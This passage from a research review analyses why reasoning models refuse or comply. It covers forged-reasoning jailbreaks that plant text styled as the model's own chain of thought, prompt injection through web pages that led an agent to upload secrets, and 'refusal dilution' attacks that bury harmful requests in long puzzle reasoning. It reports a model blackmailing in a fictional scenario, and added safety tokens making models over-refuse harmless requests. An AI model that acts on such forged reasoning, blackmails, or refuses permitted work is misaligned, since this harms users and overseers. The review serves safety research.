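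Clipped, fragmentary sentences contributed more than any other single feature, but one stock phrase accounted for 19 points of attack success. Even a missing space can be a cue. In GPT-OSS-20B's chat format, the first word of the reasoning follows a label with no space between them, which makes it a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. Only the version without the space raised CoTness strongly.

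The exact figures in this table are somewhat uncertain. The paper attributes them to GPT-OSS-20B alone, but 61% and 10% are also its averages over all six models, and elsewhere it reports more than 80% for GPT-OSS-20B. It also gives the CoTness of fully restyled text as 20% here and 29% in another analysis. Attack success falls or holds steady each time CoTness falls, and this pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

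### Role confusion before the first word

Ye and colleagues ran all 313 StrongREJECT attacks through GPT-OSS-20B and used the probes to measure the average CoTness of each kind of text. The forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness and only 3% Userness, although it sat under user labels. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68% CoTness. After restyling, the forged text's CoTness fell to 29% and its Userness rose to 63%, so the model mostly represented it as user text.

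Forged reasoning can score higher on CoTness than genuine reasoning. The essay suggests this is because forgeries pack in the typical markers of reasoning more densely. CoTness was low at the start of the forged text and rose as the model read on, until it matched or passed the level of genuine reasoning. In restyled text, it never reached that level.

The same pattern appeared in the agent experiment. Forged reasoning inside a web page averaged 84% CoTness, while the command next to it averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. The model therefore represented the forged reasoning as its own thinking and, less firmly, the command as an instruction from the user.

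The researchers then pooled the original and restyled forgeries, 626 attempts in total, and grouped them by CoTness. Attack success rose almost steadily from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. The researchers measured CoTness from the input alone, before the model had written anything, so role confusion comes before compliance and the reading cannot be a by-product of the answer.

### Why reasoning carries trust

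Forged text that a model takes for its own reasoning would do little harm if the model then checked it. Ye and colleagues argue that models generally don't, because checking would defeat the purpose of reasoning. A model writes out intermediate conclusions so that later tokens can build on them, and writing them out would save no work if the model had to derive each one again. Training therefore rewards later text for relying on earlier reasoning, and the model learns to act on whatever it represents as reasoning.

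According to the essay, forged reasoning gets its authority from appearing in the reasoning role. A model can weigh a user's argument that a request is harmless against its safety training, but the same words in the reasoning role look like the end of a deliberation that has already taken place. The essay adds that forged reasoning keeps working on more extreme requests, where jailbreaks that rely on persuasion tend to weaken.

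The argument also predicts that training models to recognise forged reasoning will have drawbacks. A model can resist an injected instruction either by registering that the text comes from a source with no authority to give orders, or by recognising a kind of attack it saw in training. A model that cannot tell forged reasoning from its own can only do the second, so it has to be suspicious of all text that looks like reasoning, including its own. Ye and colleagues expect attackers to find wordings that escape suspicion, and expect the model to spend some of its capacity on checking itself. They also expect the chain of thought to become a worse guide to behaviour. If a model no longer reliably acts on the conclusions it writes down, people who read its reasoning learn less about why it did what it did.

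They believe this is already happening. According to the essay, newer closed models seem to resist the attack by distrusting their own reasoning, remarking in effect that a passage doesn't sound like their thinking. In an online comment, charlescye describes a strong correlation between how well models notice tampering with their earlier output and how well they resist prompt injection, but calls the observation anecdotal. Nobody has yet measured the predicted loss of faithfulness.

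Peng and colleagues' training experiment gives some reason to doubt that teaching models to distrust their reasoning must make the chain of thought much less informative. Their models learned to recover from unsafe planted reasoning, often by visibly correcting themselves in the reasoning they wrote next, which keeps the chain of thought informative. But Peng and colleagues' safety scores don't show whether a model corrected itself this way or silently ignored its reasoning, which is the case that worries Ye and colleagues.

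### Does role confusion cause compliance?

According to the theory, the style of outside text leads the model to represent it as its own reasoning, and that representation leads the model to comply. The relabelling experiments support the first step well, at least in GPT-OSS-20B. The evidence for the second step is the restyling experiment and the rise from 9% to 90%, and both have the same weakness.

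Restyling changes more than the apparent source. The rewriting model had instructions to avoid the forgeries' unusual syntax, repetition and terminology. Repeating that a request is allowed may push a model towards complying, whoever seems to have written the text. The terminology may also matter, because the safety-policy training of the GPT-OSS models will have exposed them to many passages in which a terse policy review concludes that a request is allowed and a helpful answer follows. A forgery in that style could lead to a helpful answer because the pattern is familiar, even if the model represented the text as coming from the user.

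The rise across the 626 attempts doesn't remove this problem, because half were originals and half were restyled. Suppose that originals succeeded 85% of the time and restyled versions 10%, whatever their CoTness. The group with the lowest CoTness would contain almost only restyled text and would succeed about 10% of the time. A group with equal numbers of each would succeed about 48% of the time, and the top group, almost all originals, about 85%. The success rate would rise smoothly with CoTness even though CoTness was unrelated to success within either version.

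Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer, tested this in a replication on GPT-OSS-20B with a single consumer graphics card. The main results matched the paper's in direction, but CoTness lost most of its power to predict success once Mogford held the style fixed. About 95% of the difference between the model's vectors for original and restyled text lay outside the directions that the role probes use. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, because restyling a passage changes its words, and the vectors contain a lot of information about words that is unrelated to refusal.

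Mogford then tried to change CoTness without changing the text, by steering along the probe's reasoning direction. With CoTness at about 93% for both, restyled forgeries succeeded on 4 of 16 harmful requests and originals on 12. This does not show that CoTness is only a symptom with no influence of its own, because steering along a direction built specifically to change compliance also did almost nothing. It moved the restyled forgeries from 4 successes to 3 and the originals from 12 to 10.

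Activation patching, a stronger intervention, replaces the model's vectors for one stretch of text with those from another run. When Mogford put the vectors for restyled text into runs with the original forgeries, successful attacks fell from 12 to 4. A random change of the same size had the same effect, so the drop cannot be attributed to the role directions. Mogford concludes that the causal question is open. The replication used 16 requests and one model, so it could have detected only large effects.

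In reply, charlescye agreed that the probe directions measure role perception downstream and do not drive it. The team's steering had looked promising at first but proved unreliable. charlescye instead defended the causal claim with an approach economists call instrumental variables. When researchers cannot set a cause directly, they vary something else that should affect the outcome only through that cause. If the outcome changes, the cause is probably responsible.

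The best evidence for this comes from a separate experiment on agents, in which Ye and colleagues kept a hidden command word for word the same and changed only the text around it. They used 212 different frames, some of which stated that the command came from the user or from a tool. Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Over 1,000 attempts on GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role that each frame declared. With Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, the regression coefficient was 6.01, so each 0.1 increase multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

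This is better evidence than the restyling, because the command itself never changes. charlescye argues that any hidden factor behind both Userness and success would have to vary with the real labels, respond to a false declaration and influence compliance, so it would be either the perceived role or part of it. That is hard to dispute if "role" means everything that labels convey. But user labels convey at least two things, that a person wrote the text and that the model should act on it. A frame might make a command look like something to act on without changing who seems to have written it. The data don't separate the two, so they support a claim about perceived authority better than one about perceived authorship.

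The reply also concedes that the reasoning experiment is the harder one to defend, because restyling changes many things at once. For forged reasoning, role confusion is still the best available explanation of why absurd arguments work and why plain wording fails, but the experiments have not yet isolated it as the cause.

Other researchers have found a similar link between perceived role and attack success in different models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, adapted role probes to detect injected instructions in Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Their version measures how much the injected text resembles system text. It separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.80 in Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. A measure of how far attention shifts away from the user's task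 did better on the successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89, so perceived role is one of several internal signals that accompany a successful attack. Gupta and Tembey note that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also explain such gaps, and their study did not measure CoTness.

Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and measured CoTness during attacks in just one. They could study only the answers of o4-mini and the GPT-5 models, because OpenAI does not release the weights. Style affects those answers in the same way, which fits the theory, but no one outside OpenAI can check whether it also affects the models' internal representations in the same way.

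The study also doesn't measure the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction, the two signals that would connect role confusion to refusal. Like the planted-reasoning experiments, it therefore doesn't show whether the model stops detecting harm or detects it and complies anyway. One published transcript suggests that the model still detects harm. The agent's own reasoning first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but the agent then followed the forged reasoning and uploaded them. A single transcript cannot show how common this is.

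Researchers could test this by measuring both signals at the post-instruction tokens for the same request with the original forgery, a restyled forgery and no forgery. If the refusal component stayed high there but the model still complied, the decision to comply would have to come later, in the model's own reasoning.

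## How early in the reasoning the refusal decision settles

A model refuses some borderline requests in some attempts and complies in others. Researchers can use resampling to find where in an attempt the outcome settles, without reading the model's internal vectors. They keep the first part of a reasoning trace, have the model write the rest many times, and count how many endings are refusals. The endings can differ because the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. If all of 100 continuations from a given sentence end in refusal, the outcome had settled by that sentence, whereas 50 refusals would mean it was still open.

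In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace can't show which of its sentences mattered, because it is only one of many the model could have written. They resampled traces from a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone, while sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. A model's stated reasons can therefore be a poor guide to what decided the outcome, which is a good reason to measure refusal decisions by resampling too.

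### Five traces, five answers

Yamaguchi and colleagues first tested whether the reasoning affects refusal. If the decision is settled by the end of the prompt, the outcome should be the same whichever trace the model writes. They assembled 1,946 prompts from five benchmarks, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For this test they added 500 more borderline prompts, because some models, particularly GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the main set. Each of four models wrote five traces per prompt and then five answers from each trace. A judge model, given only the prompt and the answer, scored compliance from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific, convincing help.

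They then compared the standard deviation of scores across all 25 answers to a prompt with that across the five answers that share a trace. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer from the first scores 0 while every answer from the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 among those that share a trace, so the choice of trace explains all the variation. The table gives the averages over all prompts.

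| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace cut the variation by roughly half in the distilled models and by more than 90% in GPT-OSS-20B. The halving is weaker evidence than it looks, because a set of five answers tends to vary less than a set of 25 even when the trace makes no difference. If every answer to a prompt had an independent 5% chance of differing from the rest, the standard deviation would average about 0.18 over 25 answers and about 0.09 over five, because five answers would usually all agree. That effect could account for much of the drop in the first three rows, but not for the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

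Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For a request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model wrote five traces, and Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten answers from each. Every answer scored 0 for three of the traces and 1 for the other two. Chance variation between answers would almost never produce that pattern, so the trace determined the outcome on this prompt. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern on several borderline prompts.

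### Where the outcome settles within a trace

To find the point at which a reasoning trace commits the model to refusing or complying, Yamaguchi and colleagues had the model write ten new completions from the prompt alone, ten from the prompt plus the first sentence of the trace, ten from the prompt plus the first two sentences, and so on. Each completion included the rest of the reasoning and the answer.

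They did this only for prompts on which the trace clearly decided the outcome. A qualifying prompt's scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across all its answers, but an average standard deviation of at most 0.03 among answers from the same trace. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, the first condition would mean that at least about a quarter of the answers went each way. From the qualifying prompts, they drew 32 at random for each of two models, the distilled Llama 8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

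In the distilled model, the variation between completions fell sharply in the early part of the trace and stayed low. Often it had disappeared after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it declined gradually over the whole trace, and individual traces moved towards refusal or compliance in stages.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the difference. A distilled model learns to imitate another model's reasoning, so it may learn to produce text that looks like deliberation without actually deliberating. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught it to reason about safety policies. But the two models also differ in size and developer, and with only one model of each kind, the study can't show which difference matters.

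The same family of distilled models doesn't always settle on an answer so early. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled Qwen 14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked out traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, added progressively longer portions of those traces, and sampled 100 answers for each portion. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. An outcome that depends on the first sentence may therefore be specific to refusal, or to the borderline requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected.

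### Near-identical opening sentences

Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested the first sentence on its own. They took opening sentences the distilled Llama model had written, started its reasoning with each one, and let the model finish 15 times. For the identity theft request, two openings that restated the request in nearly the same words had average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. Three other openings scored 0.87, 0.18 and 0.07.

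The main difference between the two extreme openings is that the one that led to refusal attributes the question to another person, while the one that led to compliance treats it as the model's own. Yamaguchi and colleagues published 28 openings across six prompts, and most fit this pattern. Nine of them state that someone is asking for the harmful thing, and none of the nine scored above 0.07. The other 19 ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, so leaving out the requester made compliance possible but didn't guarantee it. The six prompts were chosen for their mixed outcomes, and nobody has tested the pattern on a larger set. It fits Ye and colleagues' argument that models act on a conclusion more readily when they represent it as their own.

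When the researchers placed the same 28 openings in the distilled Qwen 7B, which learned from the same teacher, the scores followed a similar order. The opening that scored 0.98 on the Llama model scored 1.00 on the Qwen model, and the one that scored 0.00 scored 0.13. The Qwen model was more compliant overall, scoring higher than the Llama model on 20 of the 28 openings and lower on three. Yamaguchi and colleagues hypothesize that both models learned the same associations from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but they didn't try openings written by the Qwen model on the Llama model, or test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

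### Predicting the outcome from the first token

If one sentence can settle the outcome, the model might already lean one way before writing any. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, using linear probes on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used harmful prompts from two benchmarks chosen to be difficult, plus a large set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Each model answered each prompt once, and four safety classifiers voted on whether the answer was a refusal. They then trained a probe to predict that vote from the final-layer vector of the first token in the reasoning phase.

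The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a refused request above an answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was between 76% and 88%. A control that used only the first token's text did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 on harmful and harmless prompts combined.

The control rules out the possibility that the first word reveals the outcome, but it leaves open a more important one. The model has read the whole prompt by the first reasoning token, so a probe could succeed by recognising the kind of prompt that usually gets refused. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points along the prompt and found that prediction was weak for most of its length and improved sharply near the end. The model may begin to lean towards refusing or complying once it has read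 the request, or it may have registered how harmful the request is without yet settling what to do. In chat models, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the harmfulness signal at the last token of the instruction, which is about where Ri and colleagues' probes improve.

Ri and colleagues also measured the separation between refused and answered cases at each point in the reasoning, using the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors divided by the spread within the groups. The separation was large at the first token, dropped through the middle and rose again at the end. Five more models showed the same U-shape, including the distilled Llama 8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. Tokens in the middle of a trace cover many different subjects, which increases the spread within each group, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model becomes undecided.

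An early signal that lets a probe predict a model's choice accurately may have a strong or a weak effect on that choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found such a signal for a choice other than refusal, whether a model calls an external tool. In some cases a probe could read the choice before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers steered the model along the probe's direction, the choice changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. After a change, the reasoning often justified the new choice.

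### How often the outcome changes later

Ri and colleagues used resampling to test what the rest of the reasoning adds. For each prompt they sampled eight traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they sampled eight final answers and calculated the share that were refusals, $q$. Their measure, continuation variance, is the average of

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one answer in eight dissents, $q$ is 1/8 or 7/8, and the value is 4 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.4375, or about 0.44. With two dissenters it is 0.75. If each answer were a fair coin flip, the expected value would be 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, a little below 1 because eight flips rarely split exactly in half.

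At the 20% cut, the average was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further at later cuts. A value of 0.2 corresponds to each answer having about a 6% chance of differing from the usual outcome. Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly follows a course set near its beginning.

The coin-flip line is an easy baseline to beat, though, because a prompt that a model always answers will score close to zero at every cut, whatever the trace contains. Qwen3-8B refused only 6% of the harmless prompts, so its score on those would be about 0.2 even if each refusal were pure chance. A better baseline would be the variance among answers sampled from the prompt with no trace fixed, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used.

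The measure also doesn't compare one cut with another. If all eight answers were refusals at the 20% cut and all eight complied at the 100% cut, the variance would be zero at both cuts despite the reversal. Such reversals can't be very common, though. Ri and colleagues compared four models with reasoning switched on and off, sampling 32 answers per prompt in each mode. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and the other three comply more. None of the four improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point added little.

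The most direct evidence comes from reasoning traces that appear to switch between refusal and compliance. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence in the traces for 500 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15–34% of traces contained a swing from one leaning to the other. At each swing, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the swing and 100 from the trace just after it. They called the outcome locked if at least 95% of the answers sampled before the swing already went the same way.

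About 74% of the swings came when the outcome was already locked. Across all swings, 71–92% made no statistically significant difference to the answers. When a swing did make a difference, it pushed the answers toward the new leaning 87–98% of the time. Real deliberation about safety therefore happens in these models, but it is rare. The table gives the average number of swings per trace.

| Model | Swings per trace | Swings that changed the answers | Share that changed the answers |
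|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B's stance swings least often, but its swings are the most likely to matter. This agrees with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the model's decisions on borderline cases settle gradually. The two studies used different prompts, judges and methods. The stance labels are somewhat noisy, because all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences in a check.

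These measurements concern whether the text of the answer refuses or complies. In 2025, Qingyu Yin and colleagues reported a separate effect in poorly aligned models, a sharp fall in the refusal signal at the last few tokens of the reasoning. The early window in prefilled answers, where no reasoning comes first, is also a separate matter.

### How both findings can be true

The two resampling studies can both be right. The first token can predict the outcome with an AUROC of up to 0.95 while the wording of the next dozen tokens still reverses the outcome for some borderline prompts. AUROC is an average over a whole set of prompts, so it can be very high even if the probe can't predict the outcome for those prompts.

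Suppose a model always refuses 35 of 100 prompts, always answers another 35, and refuses half of the remaining 30, depending on the opening sentence. The probe has learned only which of these three groups a prompt belongs to, so it scores the always-refused prompts high, the always-answered prompts low and the borderline prompts in the middle. With 50 refusals and 50 compliances, it ranks every refusal-compliance pair correctly except those in which both prompts are borderline, where its ranking is no better than chance. These make up 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.09/2 = 0.955. The probe therefore reaches the top of Ri and colleagues' range without any information about which of the 30 borderline prompts the model will refuse.

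For prompts like the identity theft request, no probe on the first token could predict which openings lead to compliance. All five openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues tried for this request begin with the same word, and later text can't change a token's vector, so the first-token vector was the same each time. Yet the compliance scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.98, so the difference must have come from later tokens. Ri and colleagues couldn't have detected this because they gave the probe only one answer per prompt.

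In the invented set, continuation variance would also be close to zero after 20% of the trace, because the opening sentence has settled the borderline cases by then. High predictability at the first token is therefore compatible with a decisive opening sentence and little change afterwards. The prompt settles the refusal decision for most requests. The first sentence settles it for many of the rest, at least in distilled models, while in GPT-OSS-20B the decision can take longer.

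Researchers could find out how often each case arises by running the probe and the resampling on the same prompts and reporting the probe's accuracy separately for borderline prompts. Ri and colleagues trained the probe on only two of the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and neither was in the opening-sentence test.

### The refusal signal at the first token

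*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026; a different Yang from the two earlier studies) examined the same moment by measuring the refusal component. It compared three distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models of the same families, using refusal directions taken from the chat models and averaging the component over all layers. While the models read harmful prompts, the component was fairly close in the distilled and chat models. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the distilled models but stayed high in the chat models. Relative to the average size of the readings, the gap widened by 189% for the 8B model, 100% for the 14B and only 20% for the 7B.

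Yang, Yu and colleagues call this a collapse, but the comparison is uneven. On a harmful prompt, a chat model's first token is often the first word of a refusal, while a distilled model's is usually a neutral word of agreement, even in attempts that end in refusal. So a low refusal component at that token may only reflect the word, and doesn't show that the model has decided to comply.

Their intervention is better evidence that the start of the reasoning matters. Forcing the first reasoning token to be a word about safety cut compliance with StrongREJECT requests from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. Longer safety phrases of up to eight tokens did no better overall, and adding the refusal direction at the first token worked about as well as the words. So changing one token or one vector can affect a whole trace.

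The researchers then trained a single artificial token for the start of the reasoning, using 1,000 safety examples. It reduced compliance on the same benchmark to 2.2% in the 8B model and 4.8% in the 7B. A token trained in the same way for the start of the prompt gave 41.9% and 64.9%, worse than no token. This is a controlled comparison of positions, but it differs from the placement test of planted reasoning proposed earlier because the researchers trained a separate token for each position instead of moving identical text. The token at the start of the reasoning was also less effective against jailbreaks and made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, the share of requests they mishandled rose from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7B model and from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8B.

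### What this means for text planted at the start

Attackers usually plant text at the beginning of the reasoning phase, where the outcome is easiest to change in distilled models. At least for borderline requests, the model hasn't yet decided whether to refuse, so the attacker doesn't need to overturn a decision. This may help explain why 200 words from a poorly aligned model were enough to change the behavior of the distilled models in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Much of that effect could come from the first sentence, and researchers could check by planting only that sentence.

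In the resampling studies, however, the models wrote most of the traces themselves. Both sentence-by-sentence resampling and the opening-sentence test started from the model's own text, apart from the transfer to the Qwen model. This limits what the studies show about planted text. When a model always refuses a request, its own traces contain no openings that lead to compliance, so resampling them can't show what a planted opening would do. Planted text also may not have the same effect as a sentence the model would have written itself.

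In blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, Macar and colleagues tried to deter models by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. These sentences had very little effect, whether they were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model in other contexts. The models tended to ignore them or soon override them. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the behaviour disappeared entirely. If refusal works the same way, experiments on a model's own openings overstate what an attacker can achieve with planted ones.

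The difference in effect between inserted sentences and a model's own may be smaller at the very start of the reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted their sentences partway through a trace, where they could clash with the reasoning already there, whereas an opening sentence has only the prompt before it. Yamaguchi and colleagues moved openings from the Llama model to the Qwen model, where they worked about as well, but the two models learned from the same teacher, so a sentence from one probably resembles what the other would write. Yang, Yu and colleagues' safety words came from the researchers and still had a large effect.

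Ri and colleagues tested a similar defence, a five-word safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. It cut compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7% in Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 47.3% to 31.9% in Phi-4-Reasoning and from 86.9% to 68.2% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 26.5% to 22.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. Refusals of harmless prompts rose in all four models, including from 38.5% to 71.9% in Phi-4-Reasoning. The reminder made the models more cautious without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The small effect on GPT-OSS-20B is consistent with its decisions taking longer to form, though that model also had less room to improve.

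Reminders push towards refusal, which safety training already favours, so their success is only indirect evidence about planted text that argues for compliance. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) examined reasoning that favours compliance. They ran 1,000 harmful prompts through two small Qwen3 models, Olmo-3-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B, and scored the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately. Most reasoning stayed safe. Where it became harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too, and the models seldom recovered. This correlation doesn't show that the reasoning caused the harmful answers, because the models may have been going to answer those prompts anyway.

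Kim and Kumar also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recover from harmful reasoning. On harmful prompts, the model earned one reward for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning, up to a cap, and another for ending with a safe answer. They report that this model resists planted harmful openings better than conventionally trained models. Peng and colleagues got a similar result by planting bad openings during training, and their models often corrected themselves well into their reasoning. The early commitment in the resampling studies therefore seems to depend on training, and it may be weaker in models trained differently.

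## Refusal and harmfulness signals under long benign reasoning

Resampling can show when a refusal decision settles, but not how the model's internal signals change during an attack. Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured one of those signals, the refusal component, during their own attack, which prompts a model to produce very long harmless reasoning around a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 94–100% of 100 HarmBench requests in four commercial models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Those models' weights aren't public, so the internal measurements come from two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Any link between a fading signal and the commercial models' high success rates is therefore an inference from the open models.

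### The refusal component as the reasoning grows

The measurements use the refusal direction that Zhao, Fu and colleagues took from layer 25 of Qwen3-14B. Ablating the direction nearly eliminated refusal, and adding it made the model refuse nearly every request, so it is a credible measure of refusal in this model. They also checked how little these edits disturbed the model's next-token probabilities. But the ablation and addition tests used ordinary requests, so they don't show that the direction still controls refusal after tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

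The researchers gave the model a puzzle followed by a request and kept the part of its reasoning that dealt with the puzzle, about 47,000 tokens. They made shorter versions of roughly 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens by cutting from the middle. They ran the original prompt followed by each version through the model and measured the refusal component at the last token. Every version starts and ends the same way, so the final word can't explain a difference between them. They did this for harmful requests, the same requests disguised with a simple role-play template, and harmless requests.

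Even without a puzzle, the refusal component varies by layer. Harmless requests have a positive component in the middle layers and a negative one in the final layers. Harmful requests have a strong positive component from about layer 25 onwards, and the gap between harmful and harmless requests is widest in layers 25–35. Zhao, Fu and colleagues think the middle layers check whether a request is safe and the late layers register the result.

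The refusal signal in the later layers fell as the added puzzle reasoning grew longer, for both plain and disguised harmful requests. Harmless requests have little refusal signal in those layers to begin with. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same trend over a narrower range, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, but the effect was smaller.

It is less clear what this fall means for the answer. The last token in these measurements is part of the puzzle work, because the researchers left out the later reasoning in which the model considers the request. At that point the model's next few words will probably concern the puzzle, whether or not it later refuses, so a low refusal component is unsurprising. Yang, Yu and colleagues found something similar at the start of the reasoning using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer.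 The deep layers lowered the probability of words that typically open a refusal, whether the model went on to refuse or to give a harmful answer.

That objection applies equally at every length, so it doesn't explain why the measured signal falls as the reasoning gets longer. But it does mean the signal could rise again once the model turns to the request. Zhao, Fu and colleagues also compared successful attacks with failed ones, but they measured the signal at the last token of the finished answer, where it may reflect what the model has just written.

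### Dilution and attention

Zhao, Fu and colleagues call their explanation refusal dilution. In their account, tokens that express harmful intent raise the refusal component, and benign tokens lower it. As harmless reasoning accumulates, the harmful tokens receive a smaller share of the model's attention, until the refusal component is too weak to trigger a refusal.

If a request has 50 tokens and each attracts 20 times as much attention as a token of puzzle reasoning, the whole request attracts as much attention as 50 × 20 = 1,000 reasoning tokens. If we ignore the rest of the prompt, the request would get half of the total attention after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but only about 2% after 47,000.

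To look for this in Qwen3-14B, the researchers defined an attention ratio, which is the total attention on the harmful tokens in the prompt divided by the total attention on the puzzle tokens in the prompt:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} \alpha_t}{\sum_{t \in P} \alpha_t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$, $H$ is the set of harmful tokens and $P$ is the set of puzzle tokens. The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about a sixth. Limited GPU memory prevented attention measurements on longer reasoning, so the measurements don't cover most of the range over which the refusal component fell. The researchers locate the decline in layers 15–35 in one analysis and mainly in layers 25–32 in another.

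Simple dilution, as in the invented example, wouldn't change the ratio, because extra reasoning tokens would take attention from the request and the puzzle statement in the same proportion. If the ratio falls, the request is losing attention relative to the puzzle statement, which can't be explained by attention spreading over more text. One possible reason is that after more work on the puzzle, the last token's vector carries more information about the puzzle and matches puzzle text better. Arditi and colleagues saw a comparable shift in a small chat model, where a jailbreak string drew attention away from the request.

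The study's closest measure of the request's share of all attention is attention maps for ten attack samples. When the model began its harmful answer, most of its attention went to the harmless reasoning and little to the request. But the reasoning also made up most of the text, and by then the model had already started to comply. Without maps for refused requests or for short reasoning, it is hard to tell whether this pattern is specific to successful attacks.

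### Removing attention heads

A transformer's attention step uses many attention heads in parallel, each with its own attention weights. For each head in layers 15–35, Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured how consistently the attention ratio fell as the reasoning got longer, and selected the 60 heads with the strongest decline. When they ablated all 60, the refusal component flattened and harmful requests became indistinguishable from harmless ones on this measure.

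In controls with smaller sets of heads, ablating six of the selected heads weakened the refusal component more than ablating six random heads, so the effect depends on which heads are removed. Six selected heads from layers 15–23 also had a larger effect than six from layers 23–35. The researchers take this as a sign that dilution begins before the refusal decision forms. However, a head can affect only the layers after it, so earlier heads have more opportunity to change a reading taken across layers.

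The ablations show that these heads help maintain the refusal signal, but they don't show that long reasoning weakens refusal through them. Ablating a head removes everything it does, including whatever it contributes when there is no puzzle. A closer test would insert the heads' outputs from a run with short reasoning into a run with long reasoning. If the refusal component recovered, the change in those heads would be responsible for the loss. The researchers also measured the ablations' effect on the refusal component, not on the model's answers.

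In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) measured how ablating heads changes a model's answers. They trained a linear probe to separate harmful requests that models refuse from ordinary conversations that they answer, and used its output as a refusal score between 0 and 1. They then used the probe to estimate what each head contributes at the end of the reasoning, and found a small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lower the score. Ablating the strongest 3% brought attack success below 10% in poorly aligned reasoning models.

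These heads have the opposite effect to the ones Zhao, Fu and colleagues selected. The refusal component could fall because heads that support refusal attend less to the request, or because heads that suppress refusal gain influence. Zhao, Fu and colleagues selected only heads that attended less to the request as reasoning grew, so they could have missed the second cause.

### Is length the cause?

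Zhao, Fu and colleagues first ran a pilot experiment on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, in which they varied the length of the reasoning without any puzzle. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when they replaced its reasoning with a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned naturally, and 80% when a prompt encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning.

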